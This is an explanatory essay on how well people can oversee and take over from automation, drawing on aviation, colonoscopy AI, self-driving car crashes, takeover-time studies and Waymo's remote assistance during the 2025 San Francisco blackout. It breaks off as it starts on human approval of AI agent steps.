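A person who notices and understands a failure still has to do the system's job. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away automation in stages. The pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were still fairly good, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had much more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

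This partly contradicts Bainbridge's prediction about manual control, but it fits her concern about unused knowledge. Casner and colleagues also found that pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew kept more of these skills. However, the study included only 16 pilots and compared them at one point in time, rather than following them as their practice declined.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. They compared examinations done without the tool before and after its introduction. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4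 per cent. In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. If the tool caused the whole difference, then within months of its arrival the doctors found no adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found some.

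But the study was observational, and it had no comparison group of doctors who went without the tool over the same period. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, below the earlier rate without it. Since the aid normally helps doctors find more, this suggests that something else had changed. Different patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the drop.

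Even if the drop was real, the doctors may have learned to search less actively, rather than lost a skill, because a machine usually points things out. That would be closer to complacency and might be easier to reverse. An experiment that randomly assigned doctors to use the tool or work without it, then tested all of them unaided, would be much better evidence.

### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) combined these concerns into the *automation conundrum*, in which people overseeing automation become less likely to know what is going on and less able to take over as it becomes more capable and reliable.

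An operator who uses a system for 1,000 hours a year sees ten failures a year if the system fails once in 100 hours. That gives the operator plenty of practice and a regular reminder to keep checking. If engineers improve the system until it fails once in 10,000 hours, the same operator sees one failure every ten years on average. If failures occur independently at that rate, the chance of going five years without any is e^−0.5, or about 61 per cent.

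The conundrum doesn't imply that the improved system is more dangerous. The number of failures that end badly equals the total number of failures multiplied by the share the operator doesn't handle. The shares below are invented for illustration.

| | Failures per year | Share not handled | Bad outcomes per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| New system, operator as good as before | 0.1 | 5% | 0.005 |
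| New system, operator much worse | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 |

The new system is still ten times safer, even with an operator who fails half the time. At these failure rates, it could be worse overall only if operators failed less than one time in 100 with the old system and almost every time with the new one. So people's poor performance at taking over is not enough reason to argue against better automation.

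Keeping the old 5 per cent in the safety case is equally mistaken. A company that did so in this example would expect 0.005 bad outcomes a year and get ten times as many. It also couldn't learn the true share quickly from its own operators, because each would provide only one observation per decade. It would have to stage failures or collect data on them from many users.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

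On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to monitor it and intervene if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

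The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The system warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television programme, looked up about a second before the collision, and braked after it.

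The Safety Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months before the collision. It could review recordings of its operators but rarely did.

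The employee broke the rules, but a safety case has to allow for what people do after many uneventful hours, and Uber had good reason to expect some of them to look away. Its software also gave no warning until most of the remaining time had passed. More capable software would very likely have prevented this death, and much simpler automatic braking might have too. The converted Volvo came with an emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off while its own software was driving.

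### Tesla's Autopilot

Private drivers have less training than Uber's operator and no employer to supervise them. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road at all times. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 956 reported crashes and excluded about half, for reasons such as missing data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

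NHTSA also estimated that an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 crashes, and at least ten seconds before in 19 of these. Yet most of the drivers braked or steered very late, or not at all. Those with ten seconds' warning (about 280 metres at 100 km/h) had time to react. They either didn't notice the hazard or assumed the car would deal with it.

Like the airline accidents, these crashes don't give us a failure rate. They also don't show whether Autopilot drivers miss visible hazards more often than people driving by hand, who also hit things in plain view. Experiments have not settled the question. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation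 on, and some found about the same mental workload as in manual driving.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added warnings and controls to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had also crashed.

### The Patriot shootdowns

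Military crews can make fatal mistakes even though they are trained, disciplined and aware that errors kill people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen.

The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were very broad, and the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check with anyone else. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired.

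According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the second shootdown began with a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The crew received an order to ready the launchers. The order was meant as preparation, but because the battery was in automatic mode, readying the launchers caused it to fire. This was a mode error by the definition used for aircraft.

Both crews were working and paying attention. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to judge the machine's classification with almost no information except what the same machine gave them, which is the impossible task Bainbridge had described. The Army had also trained its crews to trust the software, even though there was reason to doubt it when it identified a missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties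 during the campaign, while Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every such attack, even a very small rate of misidentification could produce more false targets than real ones.

The Board recommended giving operators more control over the system. That can work only if they also get better information, such as a link to other radars, and enough time to use it. But a crew that doubts every warning will eventually doubt a correct one, and delay is dangerous when a real missile is a minute away.

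## How long does a driver need to take over, and how long is there?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A driver in a Level 3 car, who may have been reading a moment earlier, typically has only seconds after a takeover request. *Takeover time* is the time from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate control input. It has to leave enough of the time budget for the driver to do something useful, such as steering around a stopped lorry.

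### From the request to steady control

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads on a phone, and it detects an obstruction it can't handle. A successful takeover then goes roughly like this:

1. The car issues a takeover request.
2. The driver looks up at the road.
3. They put the phone down and move their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.
4. They brake or steer deliberately for the first time, which ends the takeover time.
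5. They carry out the manoeuvre, correct it if it isn't working, and settle into steady driving.

*Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) describes physical, visual and mental preparations that happen at the same time, and any of them can finish last. For example, a driver who is eating may know they have to brake while still looking for somewhere to put the food.

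Researchers usually count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. A driver can pass these low thresholds while still trying to work out what is wrong, as the Air France crew were when they moved their controls. McDonald and colleagues suggest that some drivers brake to give themselves time to decide what to do. Others may start to change lanes and then find a car beside them.

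A very short takeover time can be a bad sign. Drivers react fastest in emergencies, and in several experiments these fast reactions involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

Drivers take much longer to regain steady control than to make their first input. In an experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), described by McDonald and colleagues, the automation switched itself off once the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. Drivers needed about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it fully. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds. The experiment reasonably approximates a *silent failure*, in which the automation can no longer handle the situation and gives no warning.

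### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) contains the largest collection of measurements, with 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies and 4,556 participants. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72.

The range is so wide partly because drivers were given very different tasks in different studies. In one, drivers only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. The 19.79-second mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

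Comparisons within the same study are more informative, because they change one condition and keep the others the same.

| Condition | Average difference in mean takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 s slower |
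| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 s slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |
| Getting a request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies, so they could easily change.

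Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating how fast people can react from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. The same distinction could also explain why the meta-analysis found no consistent effect of age. Older people have slower reactions in simple tests, but they may take over promptly out of caution, or become less absorbed in other tasks.

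Takeover time therefore depends partly on the time budget, so engineers can't treat it as a fixed human limit. A study may report a low average because it gave its participants very little time. McDonald and colleagues estimate that drivers take about 0.27 seconds longer to take over for each extra second of time budget. If a manufacturer lengthens the budget by five seconds, drivers take over about 1.4 seconds later and still have about 3.6 more seconds for the manoeuvre.

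Traffic density also affects how quickly drivers take over. A meta-analysis by Gold and colleagues (2017), which McDonald and colleagues report, found that drivers were slowest at about 16 vehicles per kilometre and faster when the road was emptier or fuller. The suggested reason is that drivers can see at once whether they can change lanes when the road is empty or packed, but have to work it out in moderate traffic. If that's right, the delay is mostly thinking time, which a louder alarm won't shorten much.

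### Takeovers without an emergency

Most experiments put an obstacle in front of the car, but many real takeovers would be routine, such as when the car nears its motorway exit. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers take over with no hazard ahead. The drivers either read a newspaper or watched the system until they were asked to take over.

Drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, the car would have travelled about 800 metres during the slowest takeover. Drivers who were reading took longer to respond, and their times varied more.

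The slowest of these drivers could probably have been much quicker in an emergency, since nobody had told them to hurry. But the conditions were easy, and the oldest driver was 52. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that the requests came 30 to 45 seconds apart, which gave participants little chance to become absorbed in the newspaper or forget their task.

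Stanton told The Engineer that designers have to accommodate the full range of response times rather than rely on the mean or median.

### How often would ten seconds be too short?

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and found that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most drivers taking a few seconds and a minority taking much longer. In one of the experiments it lists, by Li and colleagues (2018), older drivers who were reading when the request came took a mean of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds.

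A common way to describe skewed times is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal curve. The mean and standard deviation are enough to work out its two parameters:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) ≈ 0.166, so σ ≈ 0.407

μ = ln(4.33) − 0.166 / 2 ≈ 1.383

The median is e^1.383, or about 4.0 seconds. The share of drivers who need longer than some limit *t* depends on how many standard deviations ln(*t*) lies above μ, and equals the area under a normal curve beyond that point.

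For 7 seconds: (ln 7 − 1.383) / 0.407 ≈ 1.38, which leaves about 8 per cent

For 10 seconds: (ln 10 − 1.383) / 0.407 ≈ 2.26, which leaves about 1.2 per cent

Ten seconds is more than twice the mean, but in 1.2 per cent of takeover requests, or 12,000 in a million, the driver has not made a first input by then. Reducing that to one in a million would require a time budget of about 28 seconds.

The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. With a normal curve and the same mean and standard deviation, only about 0.1 per cent of takeovers would last more than ten seconds. Small experiments can't show which shape is more accurate. Many takeover studies have about 20 participants. If each takes over once and has a 1.2 per cent chance of exceeding ten seconds, there is a 79 per cent chance that none of them will.

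The true share could be lower or higher than 1.2 per cent. Li and colleagues used a situation with little urgency, so these drivers would probably have been faster with a hard limit of ten seconds. But the calculation covers only the time to the first input, and the driver must then complete the manoeuvre. Another experiment in the review found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds after the first input to keep collisions below the level its researchers had set. If that also held for the older readers, a ten-second budget would leave them 6 seconds to make the first input, and about 16 per cent would take longer. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments with different drivers and situations.

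Old age isn't the main reason for slow takeovers. The younger drivers in the same experiment took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. The same method puts 0.8 per cent of their takeovers above ten seconds, or 8,000 in a million.

### Would real drivers be faster or slower?

Almost all of these measurements come from driving simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, so they may respond less urgently than on a road, which would make the measured times too long.

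Other features of the experiments make the times too short. Participants often take over several times in one session, and the second takeover is about a second faster than the first. The owner of a reliable car might get an urgent request once in several months, so the first attempt is the better guide. Participants also know that the experiment is about driving and that something is likely to happen. Zhang and colleagues point out a more serious bias in that the mean excludes participants who never reacted.

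Favarò and colleagues (2019), cited by Liang and colleagues, analysed 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The mean takeover time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer, and the overall mean was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. These were probably mostly test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are little guide to how quickly someone reading a newspaper would take over.

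The averages are probably reasonable for alert people who expect a request, and the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute times. The evidence is weakest for extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget, because accidents may come from cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Some drivers never respond, like the Autopilot drivers who had ten seconds to see a hazard and did nothing.

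### Choosing a time budget

Liang and colleagues list experiments whose recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, but Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers given seven seconds had poor situation awareness.

These recommendations depend on which times each team tested. One team compared 2, 5 and 8 seconds and recommended 5, while another compared 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and recommended 15. The teams also had different goals. Older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15, whereas a team that wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe tested times of up to a minute and considered 10 seconds acceptable.

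Liang and colleagues think that no fixed number will suit everyone and propose an *adaptive time budget*:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. In the experiments compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of about 6 seconds after a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. With a 6-second buffer, a car might give 8 seconds' warning before it reaches its limit if the driver is watching the road, and 11 seconds' warning if the driver is holding a phone.

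They also propose that takeover outcomes are poor if the time budget is too short, improve as it grows, and get somewhat worse again when it is needlessly long. Researchers have yet to quantify this inverted U. Drivers with too little time brake and swerve harder and crash more often, whereas the measured losses from too much time are mostly in comfort and efficiency. However, a driver who sees nothing wrong might dismiss an early request as a false alarm. When in doubt, it still seems better to give a few seconds too many than too few.

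An adaptive budget has two practical problems. First, the car must predict how long this particular driver will need, but it can detect whether their hands are on the wheel far more easily than whether they understand the traffic. Second, the car can warn the driver early only if it detects its own limit early. It can predict the end of a motorway section minutes in advance, but to give an 11-second warning of an obstacle at 130 km/h, it must detect the obstacle from about 400 metres away, and a silent failure gives no warning.

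Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles, rather than further efforts to reduce takeover time. This partly supports the critics who want more capable systems, because a car that relies on a human needs considerable ability of its own just to give that human enough time to take over.

### What the car does if nobody responds

The United Nations (2020) drew up Regulation 157 for automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car along a motorway without the driver watching. The regulation came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. Amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023 and added rules for changing lanes.

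Under the regulation, which MarkLines reproduces, the car must switch off any on-board display the driver is using for other activities as soon as it issues a takeover request. But the driver may still be holding a phone or a book, and handheld devices cause much longer delays than hands-free tasks.

The car keeps driving after the request. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, and it stays in control while it does so. The regulation requires it to wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning this manoeuvre, except in a severe failure, when it may begin immediately.

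The 12,000 drivers in a million who had not reacted within ten seconds would therefore be in cars that were braking by themselves. From 130 km/h, a car braking at a moderate 4 metres per second squared needs about 9 seconds and 160 metres to stop. A stationary car in a motorway lane is still dangerous, especially at night, but much less dangerous than a moving car that no one is controlling.

An automatic stop protects a driver who responds late, but it does much less for one who takes over before understanding the situation, because the driver can override the system at any time. A driver who does this after three seconds has a fast takeover time, but may have taken control from a car that was about to stop safely.

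### Why Mercedes and BMW dropped Level 3

In 2026 Mercedes and BMW both removed Level 3 from their revised flagship models. The new S-Class no longer offers it (heise online, *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*), and BMW planned to discontinue its system with the new 7 Series in April (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*).

Both systems were expensive and worked in few places. BMW's cost €6,000 and drove only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, mainly in traffic jams. The Mercedes system could reach 95 km/h in Germany. According to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, the US version cost $2,500 a year and worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph.

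Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed US regulation and the value of the system to customers. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable (S&P Global, 2026). S&P Global adds that the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, which makes the business riskier. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 because of high costs, complex testing and limited interest from buyers.

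The withdrawals don't show whether drivers could cope with takeovers. None of these companies gave failed takeovers as a reason, and cars that drive themselves only at low speeds, in good weather and in small numbers produce few difficult takeovers to learn from. S&P Global notes that carmakers from China to North America still intend to offer Level 3, although it expects Level 3 to grow much more slowly until 2030 than advanced Level 2 systems.

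Mercedes and BMW now sell those Level 2 systems instead of their Level 3 ones. BMW's replacement costs about €1,450 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, as long as they keep watching the road. It is cheaper and more useful for the buyer, but it makes the driver liable again. It also requires constant monitoring, which people do badly, at more than twice the speed BMW's Level 3 system allowed.

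## Can remote staff be the fallback for a whole fleet?

A Level 3 car has someone in the driver's seat, but a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, may carry only a passenger in the back or nobody at all. When it can't resolve a situation, it gets help from someone in an office, possibly on another continent, who also covers many other vehicles. This saves the company the cost of a driver in every car, but a single event can create more work than the remote staff can do.

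### Remote driving and remote assistance

The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) distinguishes two jobs. A *remote driver* does some or all of the driving in real time from outside the driver's seat. In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, and the vehicle keeps driving itself.

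| | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Must be short and steady, because every correction arrives late | Can be longer, if the vehicle checks the advice against its current surroundings |
| Bandwidth | Continuous live video of the surroundings and an unbroken control link | Enough to show the scene in question; an interruption delays the answer |
| Understanding of the scene | Everything nearby that moves, at every moment | Enough to answer one question |

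*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US companies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely only as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h), which reduces the distance travelled during the delay to about 1.3 metres.

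Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses remote assistants, with a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff in the Philippines. The extra tenth of a second is small compared with the time a person needs to look at a scene and answer, though Senator Markey's office treats it as a safety risk. Wrong advice is a better reason to worry. Every company assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

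Remote assistance is too slow to serve as the fallback in an emergency. Waymo puts the average wait for an answer at "a matter of seconds". A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in five seconds, and in Tempe the Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds after its sensors first detected her. A remote worker also has to be free to answer, and the network has to work.

The vehicle therefore needs a fallback of its own. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), submitted for the driverless-truck company Aurora, says that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, replying to the same inquiry, likewise said that it doesn't use remote requests to avoid collisions.

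Remote assistants can help a vehicle continue after it has dealt with the immediate danger. They suggest a way around an obstacle, judge an unusual road closure, talk to the police or arrange a tow. Waymo's assistants wait in a pool and answer requests from one car at a time, rather than watching particular cars. They avoid long, uneventful monitoring, which people do badly, but they start each request without having followed the drive, and they may never have seen the street before.

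Remote assistance, like approving each action, is safe only if the vehicle can wait somewhere safe. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3 rather than Level 4. He wants the standard to specify how safe a minimal risk condition must be.

### How many vehicles can one person look after?

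Robotics researchers have a standard estimate, which they call the *fan-out*:

vehicles per person = (time a vehicle can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose that each car drives itself for 59.5 minutes, then needs 30 seconds of help. One person can look after 59.5 / 0.5 + 1 = 120 such cars, where the added 1 is the car being helped while the other 119 drive themselves. A fleet of 1,000 therefore needs 8.3 people, or nine in practice.

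This is an upper limit, because it assumes that each request arrives just as the previous one ends. Real requests bunch together. If they arrive at random and handling times vary around 30 seconds, standard queueing formulas imply that about three-quarters of requests would have to wait because all nine people would be busy, and that those waits would average 45 seconds. With 15 people, only about 3 per cent would have to wait, typically for less than five seconds.

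Even that calculation treats the cars' requests as independent. A blackout, a flood or a faulty software update affects many cars at once, so their requests become *correlated*. If 15 staff each answer two requests a minute, they can answer 1,800 an hour, which is enough for 1,000 cars that each send one request in an ordinary hour. But if all 1,000 requests arrive within the same ten minutes, the staff can answer only 300 of them in that time.

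Answered in ten minutes: 15 × 2 × 10 = 300

Still waiting: 1,000 − 300 = 700

Time to clear the queue: 700 / 30 ≈ 23 minutes

The last car in the queue waits another 23 minutes, although the staff handle no more requests than in the ordinary hour. Waits get longer if a car that has crossed one dark junction soon reaches another and sends a new request. The queue then never clears, and each car gets an answer about once every 33 minutes. Stopped cars also block other cars, which may then need help too.

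The company could hire more people. Fifty could handle 100 requests a minute, but in an ordinary hour they would be busy only 17 per cent of the time. The company could instead take cars off the road when the staff fall behind, or build cars that need less help.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But the cars sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer.

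According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The timeline below combines the accounts that Waymo (2026) and the city gave the state regulator. The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the views of the police, the fire department and emergency dispatchers.

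| Time | Waymo | Emergency services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark. The cars cope without notable problems for some hours. | |
| 14:20 | | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to let other units in. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. | Around this time, dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline. |
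| About 17:00 | Requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down. | |
| 17:14 | | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 17:32 | | Firefighters set out for a burning building. A Waymo car blocks one unit, and a dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo at 17:53. |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the effort to park or recall its cars. | |
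| 18:00–20:00 | | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesman said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and emergency crews moved two.

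The count of 1,593 stops isn't a measure of how often the cars failed at dark signals, because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and one car could stop several times. Waymo's account also omits how many requests its staff received and how long the cars waited, so nobody outside the company can tell how closely the evening resembled the example of 1,000 cars and 15 staff.

City officials emphasised the extra work for people who were already busy. Dispatchers were handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41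 minutes.

SFMTA admits that its records can't always separate the harm done by stopped cars from the effects of the power cut, and it thinks its staff recorded too few incidents because they were busy. The delayed ambulance is harder to attribute to the power cut. Dispatchers had also had trouble with the hotline in June 2025, when they called five times during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo. During the blackout, the mayor phoned the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

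### Was it a failure of the cars or of the company?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble. By Waymo's account, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Koopman was more worried about an earthquake, in which thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads.

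Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator, argued that the blackout could have been planned for, telling Axios that California loses power all the time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she said that remote staff exist for moments when the system doesn't respond as it should, and that the federal government should require backup capacity for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size.

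Experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo attributes the stops to the backlog, which fits reasonably well with the many stops that ended with the car driving on. But a larger disaster could easily disable the network too, and then more remote staff wouldn't help.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the blackout, it gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Its operations team can now also mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests and leaves more of these decisions to the cars. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert.

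That partly supports the critics who want more intelligent systems. The cars could already cross dark signals, and Waymo mostly changed the rules for when they had to request permission. An alert and an earlier suspension would have prevented many of the blockages without any change to the driving software. The new information about power cuts won't help much after an earthquake, when the cars might send requests about rubble, broken roads and evacuation routes.

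### What companies and regulators disclosed in 2026

At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo still declined to say how many of its cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figures three weeks later. In February, Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

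Waymo keeps its working ratio confidential, and it differs from this one because not every car is on the road at once. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. But seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 paid trips in that time, so the average trip can use at most about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time. Remote staff clearly aren't driving the cars, but we can't tell from a weekly average whether there are enough of them on an evening when many cars need help at once. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added, KQED reports.

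Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. This ties the size of the fleet to how many cars the staff can support, a link Waymo lacked for most of an hour. But it doesn't address the cars already on the road when a blackout begins.

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must also direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The state can restrict the size of a company's fleet.

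In California, remote drivers need a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a driving licence, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes. The state accepts foreign licences. Markey objects to this and has announced a federal bill that would set standards for delay, location and qualifications, and require reporting.

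The 30-second limit covers calls from emergency crews, so a company could meet it while its own cars wait much longer for an answer. Under the new reporting rules, companies must report when a car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. More than 96 per cent of the 1,593 long stops during the blackout would not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The state's utilities regulator collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but the companies say the data is confidential, and San Francisco has asked the regulator to reject those claims.

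## Can people catch and stop the mistakes of AI agents?

A Waymo assistant answers a question about one street, but someone who oversees an AI agent may face dozens or hundreds of questions a day, on anything from deleting a file to emailing a customer. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix some software. The agent takes perhaps a hundred steps in a few minutes as it reads and edits files, runs tests, looks up an error message on the web and tries again. Many agents ask permission before a step that could do damage, so the programmer is the fallback when the agent is about to make a mistake.

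### Many small steps and no visible hazard

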